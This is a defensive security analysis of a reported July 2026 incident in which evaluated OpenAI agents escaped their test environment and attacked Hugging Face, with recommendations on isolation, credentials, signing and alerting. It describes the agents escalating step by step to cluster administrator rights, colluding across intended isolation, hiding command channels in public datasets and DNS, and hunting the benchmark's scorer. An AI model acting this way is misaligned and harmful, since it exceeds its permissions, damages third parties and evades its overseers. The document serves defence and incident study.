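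### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Once out of the test environment, the models looked for material about the benchmark on Hugging Face. Hugging Face describes the attacker as a single agent, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

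Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Most failed, and Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* notes that 4,914 of them took place elsewhere during the first two days. The true total is probably higher, because Hugging Face worked largely from logs on one outside machine that the agents had used as a base.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, by OpenAI's count, and gained root access (full control) on at least one node. They also downloaded four private code repositories and read records of searches made on the dataset server. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

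Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that customers host there), and its published packages and container images were clean. The agents' goals partly explain this. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Neither goal required damaging anything, and an attacker with a different goal could have done much more harm with the same access.

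### From one pod to several clusters

Most of the escalation happened on 11 July. The times below are in UTC and come from noze and from Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which both follow Hugging Face's timeline:

1. At 10:10, code in a worker's pod read the pod's service-account token, a credential that Kubernetes gives a pod for talking to the cluster.
2. The code obtained the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service and used them to identify itself to the cluster as the node.
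3. As the node, it requested tokens belonging to a storage driver, a program with much wider permissions.
4. At 19:53, the agents created a privileged pod, which has access to the machine underneath it, and gained root on the node.
5. At 19:59, they logged in to the dataset server's internal database with a password from the worker's environment.
6. Between 20:23 and 21:32, they read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that held 136 keys.
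7. At 21:23, one of those keys let them join the company's private network.
8. At 22:43, another gave them administrator rights on two clusters within a second.

The escalation took about twelve and a half hours. Delinea notes that the agents found valid credentials and used them as the software allowed, so they never had to defeat a login system.

### Which limits held and which failed

| Control | Boundary | Result |
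|---|---|---|
| Permissions of the node's cloud role | Between one machine and the rest of the cloud account | Held |
| Private link to the hub's main database | Between approved networks and all others | Held |
| Build-system policy | Between proposed code and published software | Mostly held |
| Access to the metadata service | Between a pod and its node | Failed |
| Rules against privileged pods | Between a pod and the machine's operating system | Missing |
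| Password for the dataset server's database | Between a worker and stored records | Failed |
| Credential of the shared service connector | Between one cluster and the next | Failed |

The **node's cloud role** let the agents view cloud resources, but according to Delinea, the role's policy refused every call that would have changed one. Delinea also reports 84 refusals when the agents tried to reach the credential store and the cluster's keys. The destructive calls were dry runs, in which AWS checks the caller's permissions without carrying out the action. The refusals are still good evidence because AWS applies the same permissions to a dry run, but they cover only the actions the agents tried.

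The hub's main database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and two attempts to reach it timed out. The dataset server's database accepted a fixed password from a compromised node, though Hugging Face found no changes to it and no sign of bulk copying. A network limit blocks even an attacker who has a valid password, provided the attacker is outside the permitted network.

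The **build-system policy** is harder to judge. Anzenna and Delinea both list it among the controls that worked, because it stopped a malicious build script from running as the agents intended. But OpenAI later reported that the agents changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and got the build system to send a signal over the network. The request was then closed, and nothing reached a release. So the policy protected the published software but did not stop all of the agents' code from running.

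Metadata access did so much damage because Kubernetes lets each node request the tokens it has to supply to its pods. Anyone who can pass as the node can therefore obtain the identity of any pod on it. The node's own identity was fairly weak, and when one GPT-5.6 agent tried to use it to read the cluster's secrets directly, the cluster denied the request. Using the storage driver's token got round this restriction. The security firm Calif had described the same method some years earlier, and noted that most operators pay no attention to which pods share a node.

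**Rules against privileged pods** might have stopped the agents at the next step. The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule prevented it from attaching the node's own files to one. Limiting that permission or adding such a rule would have blocked the agents' route to root.

The **shared connector**, a tool for managing access to clusters, did the most to spread the intrusion. Hugging Face had given it one credential for many clusters and put that credential in Kubernetes' built-in administrator group. OpenAI reports that the agents used it to list about 54 destinations. Hugging Face says the agents had administrator rights on two clusters at once and could reach most of the others, but OpenAI confirms administrator-level access to one and a privileged pod in another.

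A single read also exposed all 136 keys because they were stored in one object. One of the stolen secrets was a key for signing identity tokens, which let the agents issue valid tokens of their own. Delinea, following the July timeline, reports that the agents used these forged tokens only to read their own datasets. OpenAI's August report contradicts this, stating that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

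### The same route in 2024

Wiz's researchers had followed much of this route two years earlier, starting with a pickle model on Hugging Face's model server and using the metadata service to reach the cluster's secrets.

Wiz recommended the newer version of the metadata service with a hop limit, and Hugging Face worked with Wiz on a fix. But according to noze, Hugging Face blocked pods from the metadata service across the whole cluster only after the July 2026 intrusion. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 fix covered the systems that ran models but not those that processed datasets, though neither company has published enough detail to confirm this.

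Wiz also found that one customer could overwrite another's container images in a shared registry. This problem does not seem to have recurred. After the 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face found that its published images matched their expected checksums.

A fix to one service can easily be lost when another team builds a similar service or moves to a new cluster. Making the metadata block the default on every cluster, with exceptions only on request, would have covered the dataset workers too.

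### Workers without secrets

The most useful change is to leave the worker with nothing worth stealing. A hub can split the preview job between two programs, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor downloads the file with its own token but never interprets it. It then starts a fresh worker with no passwords or cloud role, passes it the file and waits for the rows. When the worker finishes, the supervisor checks that the result is plain data of a reasonable size, saves it and destroys the worker.

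Keeping credentials out of the worker's environment would have made the HDF5 flaw nearly harmless. The malicious file could still have put the environment variables into the preview, but they would have contained no credentials. A firewall can't replace this measure, because a preview worker is meant to publish part of what it reads, and any secret it can reach can end up in the preview rows.

Using each worker for only one job also removes whatever an attacker leaves on it. According to OpenAI, the agents installed a small control program on the workers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. On a one-use worker, the program would have lasted only until the job ended. The agents could have uploaded another file but would have had to start again each time.

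The main drawback of removing the worker's credentials is the engineering work. To show the first 100 rows of a very large dataset, today's worker can fetch just the parts it needs. A worker without credentials has to request each part from the supervisor, or use a link that opens one file for a few minutes. Some data libraries are built to open files directly and would need changes. The supervisor also becomes a valuable target, so its code should be short and never load the formats it passes along.

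### Micro-virtual machines and gVisor

Ordinary containers on a node share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code escape its container. This happened on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, when agents adapted a public exploit for a recent Linux flaw, escaped from a container and gained root on the machine. After the incident, iximiuz Labs, a training site for container engineers, recommended that operators stop running untrusted work on a shared kernel.

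A micro-virtual machine, or micro-VM, gives each job its own small kernel and uses the processor's virtualisation features to separate the job from the host. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the micro-VM, to reach the host. gVisor instead places a program between the container and the host's kernel. This program handles most of the container's requests itself, so the container can reach much less of the host kernel's code. Kubernetes lets an operator choose either for a group of pods through a setting called RuntimeClass.

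Neither would have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion on its own. The agents used a stolen token to create a privileged pod, which gave them root, and they could have sent the same requests from inside a micro-VM with the same credentials and network access. Stronger isolation is therefore the step after removing the secrets. It matters more then, because a kernel flaw is one of the few routes left.

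OpenAI's experience also shows why network limits should be enforced outside the virtual machine. On 9 July an agent gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked its attempt to connect to the internet. It got out only by attacking the package proxy, which those controls allowed it to use. OpenAI has since required micro-VMs for all work in that research environment, and at first blocked all outbound access from the environment.

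### Outbound traffic denied by default

Kubernetes network policies let an operator block all outgoing connections from a group of pods except those to listed destinations. The cluster's network software enforces the policy outside the pod, so code in the pod can't turn it off. The policy can block access to the metadata service, the cluster's control interface and internal databases as well as the internet.

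Operators have to maintain the list and find out which connections the workers use, usually by recording traffic for a while before enforcing the list.

One of the two remaining gaps is that a worker allowed to contact the hub can use it as a message channel, and an allowlist of host names will not block this. The agents' control program did so, sending its results to a public dataset on Hugging Face and reading its commands from there. The supervisor arrangement closes this gap by letting the worker read only one particular upload and write nowhere.

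The other gap is DNS, the system that turns host names into numerical addresses. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents sent data out through DNS requests. Code can put stolen data into a host name under a domain the attacker owns. When the cluster's name server looks up that name, it passes the data to the attacker's server, even if the firewall would block a direct connection. Workers should therefore get answers only for approved names, or have no DNS if a supervisor gives them their files.

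### Short-lived workload identity

Some processes, including the supervisor, need access to storage or a database. Workload identity gives them this access without a stored password. The cluster gives the pod a signed token identifying its service account. The cloud provider checks the signature and exchanges the token for temporary credentials with only that account's permissions. Each program gets its own role, so it no longer needs to use the node's.

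These credentials expire, often within an hour, but expiry alone would have helped little against the July agents. The agents logged in to the database six minutes after gaining root on the node, and even the shortest temporary credentials of the kind Delinea describes last 15 minutes. Code still running in the pod can also request new ones. The narrower permissions matter more during an attack, because a worker whose identity can read only one storage folder is of little use to an intruder, however long the credential lasts.

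Credential expiry helps more after an intrusion than during it. Hugging Face had to replace all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents never accessed, and it rebuilt a core cluster from scratch as a precaution. When credentials are shared and never expire, an operator can't easily tell which ones an intruder might still have.

Tailscale, whose private-network software Hugging Face used, reached a similar view. The agents had used one reusable Tailscale key to add 181 machines of their own to the network. Tailscale argues that this key did not need to exist, because its software can also accept workload identities. For systems that can't accept them, it describes two alternatives. A vault can hold the permanent credential and issue temporary ones, or a proxy can add the credential to each request so that the client never receives it. Tailscale admits that a vault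 takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. It sells a proxy product, and its claim that this product would have protected all 136 keys assumes that a customer had fully installed it.

An attacker who steals a signing key can produce any number of valid tokens, so the key should stay in a separate service that signs approved requests and never releases it.

### Admission rules

An admission rule checks a request to create or change something in a cluster before the cluster accepts it. Rules can reject pods that would run in privileged mode, attach the node's files or share its network. Kubernetes includes a set of these rules in its pod security standards, and Anzenna recommends the strictest level, called "restricted". Such a rule would have rejected the pod that gave the agents root, even though their token was valid.

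But some of the cluster's own software needs these privileges. Storage drivers and monitoring tools often have to use the node's files, so the operator has to make exceptions. The safety of an exception for a whole section of the cluster depends on which accounts can create pods there. The token stolen in July belonged to a storage driver, the kind of program likely to have an exception. Operators therefore need to review who can create pods as well as what pods may do.

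Admission rules also have no effect on someone who already controls a node, and an administrator can turn them off. The rules could not have contained the agents once the shared connector had given the agents administrator rights. Anzenna found no such rules among the repairs in the July timeline, but Hugging Face had listed "stricter admission controls" in its first disclosure.

### A separate account for untrusted files

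The broadest measure is to process strangers' files in a separate cluster and a separate cloud account. By default, a role in one cloud account has no access to another account's resources. An attacker who takes over every worker and node in the separate account can then reach only public uploads and some temporary results.

Running sensitive and untrusted pods on separate nodes is a cheaper first step, and would have fixed the problem Calif raised about them sharing a machine. It doesn't help if the cluster stores secrets for other services, as Hugging Face's did.

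An operator who uses a separate account has to maintain a second set of networks, monitoring and software updates, and can't share some idle capacity between accounts. The separation can also fail unnoticed if an administrative tool connects the accounts with one powerful credential. Hugging Face had many clusters, but the shared connector joined them. According to Delinea, its staff have since shut the connector down and begun rebuilding it.

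Private datasets need more care because the account would hold customers' confidential files. Limiting each worker to one job and one dataset keeps a malicious upload from reaching the other datasets.

### Is isolation too slow for millions of previews?

Published figures suggest that starting a new virtual machine for every file need not be too slow or expensive for a hub's previews. In 2020, Amazon engineers reported that Firecracker, their widely used micro-VM system, could start a machine and reach the application's code in under 125 milliseconds, with less than five megabytes of memory overhead per machine. One server could create up to 150 machines a second.

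At that rate, one server could start a million micro-VMs in under two hours, though running the jobs would take many more servers. For a preview job that takes ten seconds, 125 milliseconds adds about 1.3% to the total time. The memory figure excludes the inner kernel and the job itself, so each micro-VM needs more memory than that.

Starting Python and loading the data libraries probably takes longer than starting the machine. Unlike a long-running worker, a one-use worker has to do this for every job. If it takes three seconds, a million previews would need about 833 extra hours of processor time, or roughly $42 at five cents an hour. A hub can reduce the delay by keeping a few clean workers ready, or by starting each one from a saved copy of a machine that has already loaded the libraries.

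gVisor's costs depend much more on the job. In a 2019 study, *The True Cost of Containing*, Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in ordinary containers, and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. The second figure matters for Python, which opens many files as it starts. If a worker opened 2,000 files at ten microseconds each, the time would rise from 0.02 seconds to about 4.3. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so a hub should measure its own jobs instead of relying on that number. Code that spends most of its time calculating slows down far less.

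The objection is stronger for model servers. A large model can take minutes to load, so a hub can't start a new server for each request, and virtual machines are more complicated to set up when they need access to graphics processors. A reasonable compromise is to give each customer's model its own isolated server, keep that server running while the model is in use, and destroy it when it falls idle. An attacker who uploaded a malicious model could then misuse its server for longer, but nobody else's model would be running there.

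## Rules, signatures, patching and detection across a hub

Isolating workers limits the harm that one malicious file can do. Other defences cover the whole hub. They include rules on which files it accepts, ways to verify who published them, and arrangements for responding to an alert at night.

### Upload and loading rules

Refusing pickle files at upload would be the strictest rule, but it would also turn away many legitimate publishers. Hugging Face instead accepts the files and relies on scanner warnings, which don't protect the hub's own programs.

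A better compromise is to keep offering pickle files for download but never open them on the hub's machines with an unrestricted loader.

Hugging Face has been stricter with datasets. A dataset repository could once include a Python script, which the company's `datasets` library ran on the user's machine to prepare the data. Later versions ran the script only if the user agreed to trust it, and version 4.0.0 removed the feature in July 2025. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* cites a search of more than 176,000 datasets that found nine malicious loading scripts, or roughly one per 20,000 datasets.

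The change broke datasets that still relied on scripts, and some users have gone back to the old version. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the suggested quick fix is to install a version older than 4.0.0, which restores both the feature and the risk. A safer fix for one well-known dataset, suggested in another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, is to load a copy that needs no script. That copy is in a different account, so the user has to decide whether to trust its owner.

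### Why the server needs its own check

Removing a feature from a library only affects machines that install the new version. A hub's workers run from container images that the hub builds, which can contain an older copy of the library or separate code that does the same job. As trackr.live points out, removing scripts from the `datasets` library did not prove that Hugging Face's servers had stopped running them.

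Hugging Face made a separate rule for its servers at some point. In *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, an undated forum thread, the company explains that it had turned off the dataset viewer for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it. A ban on scripts would not have covered the HDF5 file or the configuration template that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, since neither is a script.

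An operator can test the server by uploading a dataset whose script only writes a harmless marker file, then confirming that no type of worker runs the script. The operator should repeat the test whenever the worker images change, because rebuilding an image can easily bring back an old library. OpenAI recommends a more ambitious version, in which a company's own AI agents continuously try to break the security rules its production systems are supposed to enforce.

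### How model signing works

Model signing lets a user check that a model's files are the ones a particular publisher released. It relies on cryptographic hashes, a kind of checksum that changes if even one byte of the file does.

The main standard is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the signature covers the hashes of the files in a model's directory. Publishers can make it with a key of their own or with Sigstore, a system for signing software without a permanent key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes Sigstore's keyless method, which for a model works roughly like this:

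1. The signing tool calculates a hash for each file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, or an automated build system proves its own identity.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary signing key and soon expires.
4. The tool signs the list of hashes.
5. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, its public log.

To verify the model, the user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the signer's identity with the one the user expected. The last comparison is essential because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and pass all the other checks.

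In spring 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and delivered malware that stole information from Windows computers. According to *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), a repost of a Hacker News article, the repository drew 244,000 downloads. A valid signature from Open-OSS would not have exposed the fraud. Users would have had to require OpenAI's signature, which works only if OpenAI signs the real model.

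### What a valid signature leaves open

According to *Sentry* (2025), a valid signature lets the user verify that nobody altered a file on its way to them. It is no evidence that the file is harmless. A publisher can sign a malicious pickle, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

Even this works only if no one else can use the signer's identity. In July 2026 the agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's code repositories. If they had got a change into a release, a build system that signed releases automatically would probably have signed it.

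A signature may also cover too few files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. An attacker could alter the templates and configuration without invalidating the signature, which matters because model servers have run code from chat templates. Signing every file and checking them all when the model runs would prevent the paper's attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

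Many users also run altered versions of a model. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights with less precision to save memory. This changes the hashes, so the original signature no longer applies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each round of fine-tuning or quantisation needs new hashes and a new signature. The user then has to trust whoever made the conversion, even if the publisher signed the original files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap".

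A signature also doesn't identify the hub that supplied the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* explains that when a publisher signs one file and uploads it to two registries, both copies have the same signature.

Hashing takes time, but not enough to rule out signing. The largest models exceed a terabyte, and a machine that reads and hashes one gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes per terabyte. That delay is reasonable when a company first installs a model, but less so each time it starts another server.

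Publishers have made more progress in signing models than operators have in checking the signatures. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that operators still have to enforce the check manually when a server downloads a model. The Sigstore project has a Kubernetes add-on that verifies a model before its server starts, but only in pods the operator has labelled. Operators who rely on it should make the check the default, so that a forgotten label does not let an unsigned model through.

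### Pinning a revision

Users can pin a model to the hash of an exact commit, which protects them if someone later takes over the publisher's account. Pinning is simpler than signing and doesn't need the publisher's help. Pinning to a branch or tag gives much less protection, because the repository's owner can point either one to different files.

Somebody has to review a version before the user pins it. Pinning also keeps out later security fixes until the user updates the pin. Some models load their Python code from a second repository, which needs its own pin.

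The same idea protects against a cache that serves the wrong file. OpenAI reports that its agents made its Artifactory server store their own container image under a trusted image's name. It found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute. A job that requests the trusted image by hash instead of by name should reject the substitute.

### Abandoned account names

A model's address on a hub usually consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can publish a different model at the old address. Programs that still use the address, including code copied from tutorials, will fetch the new owner's files. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 by registering abandoned names on Hugging Face. Their code ran in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, whose model catalogues still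 listed the old addresses.

Pinning to a commit works well here because the new repository will not contain that commit, so the download fails. This is inconvenient but safe. A company that depends on the model should keep its own copy.

The hub can solve the problem for everyone by never reissuing the name of an account that has published something. Some people would be unable to use a name they like, and the hub would need a way to return names to owners who deleted their accounts by mistake. Both drawbacks seem small next to the risk to users who have never heard of pinning.

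### Leaked tokens

Users often leak access tokens by accident, for example by publishing a notebook that contains one. Hugging Face's tokens begin with the same few characters, so a program can search for them. The company runs TruffleHog, an open-source tool for finding secrets, on new uploads and emails the user if it finds a working secret. A hub can also revoke any of its own tokens that appear in a public file. This may break programs that use the token, but leaving it active lets anyone who finds it use it.

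A hub can't find every leak this way, because tokens also end up on other websites. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 one GPT-5.6 agent confirmed that some of a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed credentials still worked and used them to create a repository. The agents also used an exposed credential for a service run by another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that the agents found this credential in a public archive of leaked posts from Pastebin, a text-sharing site. They then used the account to store stolen credentials and material for further attacks.

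A token with an expiry date may expire before anyone finds it in such an archive. Narrow permissions limit the harm a token can do while it still works. A token that can only read one repository could not have created a new one. Programs that run for months need a way to renew short-lived tokens, and users who find renewal troublesome will be tempted to choose a permanent token with broad permissions. A hub can counter this by making narrow, expiring tokens the default.

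Better user tokens would probably not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, since anyone can open an account and upload a dataset. Better tokens would mainly have protected the people whose accounts the agents used. After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity.

### The alert that nobody acted on

Hugging Face's security systems detected signs of the July intrusion while it was under way, but the response came late, and accounts differ on what went wrong. Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals and using software that sorts security events with a language model. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* concludes that the correlation worked but failed to get the staff's attention. But noze, summarising the same technical report, concludes that correlation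 was missing and that nobody raised the alerts' priority.

These accounts agree that the warning signs did not get enough priority. The software most likely connected some of the signals but rated the result too low to page anyone. Hugging Face has not said outright that its paging failed, as trackr.live notes, but its announced changes include paging a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

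The agents carried out 7,677 of their 17,613 recorded actions on Saturday 11 July. They created the privileged pod at 19:53 UTC that day and gained cluster administrator rights at 22:43. An alert on the pod would have given a responder half an hour before the agents started reading the cluster's secrets, and nearly three hours before they became administrators. Their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, almost 40 hours after they gained those rights.

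The allowlist in the `datasets` library had earlier blocked repeated attempts to reach the metadata service. These were clues, but Kaspersky points out that many systems record blocked attacks as routine information. A large hub probably receives hostile requests all day, so paging someone for each would soon make the alerts useless. But a dataset has no good reason to refer to the metadata service, so even one such request from a preview worker is worth investigating.

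Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

- a worker starts a command shell or a download program;
- a process collects credentials;
- somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way;
- a new process contacts an unusual destination.

This suits preview workers because their normal behaviour is so limited. The last outcome is the hardest to detect, since the agents sent their messages through well-known public websites and Hugging Face itself. The HDF5 file read would also have escaped the first check, because it did not start a new process.

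OpenAI also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

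In OpenAI's case the alert reached people, so paging alone is not enough. Staff also need to know which findings justify stopping a system, and they need the authority to stop it without waiting for Monday. Kaspersky recommends rehearsing this at night and at weekends.

### Changes Hugging Face announced

According to its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face repaired its systems, tightened security on its clusters, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

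The promise to page someone within minutes applies to high-severity signals, so it depends on the software rating the right signals as high-severity, which it apparently failed to do in July. The company could test this by staging a harmless version of the intrusion and timing the response.

OpenAI and Hugging Face did not realise until 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

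### When a model refuses to read the evidence

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them encoded. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had split up, compressed and encrypted their data. Hugging Face used language models to decode the data, and estimates that this took hours instead of days.

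The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked many of the requests, which contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Running it there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

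The safeguards have a purpose, and Hugging Face does not argue for removing them. A user's claim to be a defender is not enough reason to lift them. According to trackr.live, Anthropic described in 2025 how attackers got help from Claude by posing as a security firm. A provider could instead verify the identity of incident responders in advance and give them wider access. Until a hub has such an arrangement, it makes sense for it to follow Hugging Face's advice and keep a capable, tested model ready on its own machines. The tests should include old attack logs, because a model that accepts every request may still misinterpret the evidence.

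### How fast is a fast patch?

JFrog argues that speed of repair now matters most in security because AI models can find unknown flaws so quickly. Companies that host Artifactory themselves have to install each update themselves. JFrog reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", and offers this as evidence that even self-hosting companies can patch quickly.

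JFrog does not explain which event it means, and the answer changes the result a great deal:

| Starting point | Date | Time to OpenAI's first patch, 4 July | Time to the later repairs, 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first misuse Artifactory to reach the internet | 26 May | 39 days | 55 days |
| Agents exploit an unknown flaw to run code on it | 26 June | 8 days | 24 days |
| An alert starts OpenAI's main investigation | 19 July | – | 1 day |

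The May and June dates, and the date of the first patch, come from Willison, who took them from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat conference. OpenAI's report describes the July alert and the later repairs. The repairs of 20 July dealt with a different flaw, which the agents had found after the first patch. JFrog's figure fits only the last starting point, so it probably measures how quickly the companies acted once they were fully alert. Their speed at that stage was an achievement, but customers were exposed for much longer, and JFrog has an obvious interest in using the more flattering measure.

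The time an operator is exposed to an unknown flaw has three parts:

exposure = time to notice the attack + time to write a fix + time to install it

Fast repair shortens the last two. In OpenAI's case, most of the delay came before anyone understood what the agents were doing, so better detection would have helped more.

JFrog's case is much stronger for flaws that are already public, as the rapid attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy showed. A day is a reasonable target for patching public model servers and any proxy that is a network's only way out, whatever the flaw's severity score. If no patch exists, or the operator can't install it in time, they should turn off the affected feature.

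The operator also has to know where each component is running. A bill of materials, which lists the components of a piece of software, makes this easier to look up. CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials standard from the security non-profit OWASP, has a version that also covers models and datasets.

### Official guidance

Recent official guidance covers many of these practices. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, and includes principles on updates and on monitoring systems in use. *AI Data Security*, which American agencies including CISA and the NSA published with foreign partners in May 2025, concentrates on data. It recommends recording where data came from and using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes.

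OWASP includes the supply chain in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, and recommends signatures, file hashes, an inventory of components and a patching policy. Its 2025 list for web applications in general ranks supply-chain failures third. In that list, OWASP also added alerting to the name of its category for logging failures, reasoning that logs are of little use if nobody responds to them. Of all this advice, the point about alerting best fits what went wrong in July.

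The advice on hashes and signatures is sound, but it would not have stopped the July intrusion. The malicious files were exactly what the uploader had sent, so a signature on them would have been valid. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's priorities, which address the intrusion more directly and include strict isolation, short-lived credentials, blocked metadata access and detection that can quickly connect events across systems.

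### Who has to do what

In this table, users include the people who publish models as well as those who download them.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open pickle with an unrestricted loader | An upload runs code on the hub | Strong: Wiz did this on Hugging Face in 2024 | Hub |
| Remove dataset scripts from the library | A dataset runs code on a user's machine | Moderate: a search found nine malicious scripts | Library author |
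| Test the same rule on the server | Workers keep a feature that the library has dropped | Limited: the hub needed a separate rule for its viewer | Hub |
| Sign every file and check the signer before loading | Someone alters a model after its release | Limited: the method is sound, but few operators check automatically | User, with support from library authors |
| Pin an exact commit | An account changes hands or its owner changes the files | Moderate: follows from how commit hashes work | User |
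| Never reissue a publisher's account name | A stranger publishes at a trusted address | Moderate: researchers demonstrated the attack in 2025 | Hub |
| Find and revoke leaked tokens | Strangers use credentials left in public | Strong: OpenAI confirms that its agents did so | Hub and user |
| Issue narrow tokens that expire | An old leak gives lasting or broad access | Moderate: a credential from a public archive still worked in July | Hub and user |
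| Page someone who has authority to stop the system | An alert goes unanswered | Strong: both Hugging Face and OpenAI had warnings | Hub |
| Keep a tested model for analysing attacks | Commercial safeguards block an investigation | Moderate: one well-documented case | Hub |
| Patch exposed servers within about a day | Attackers use a newly published flaw | Strong for public flaws, weak for unknown ones | Library author to release the fix, hub to install it |
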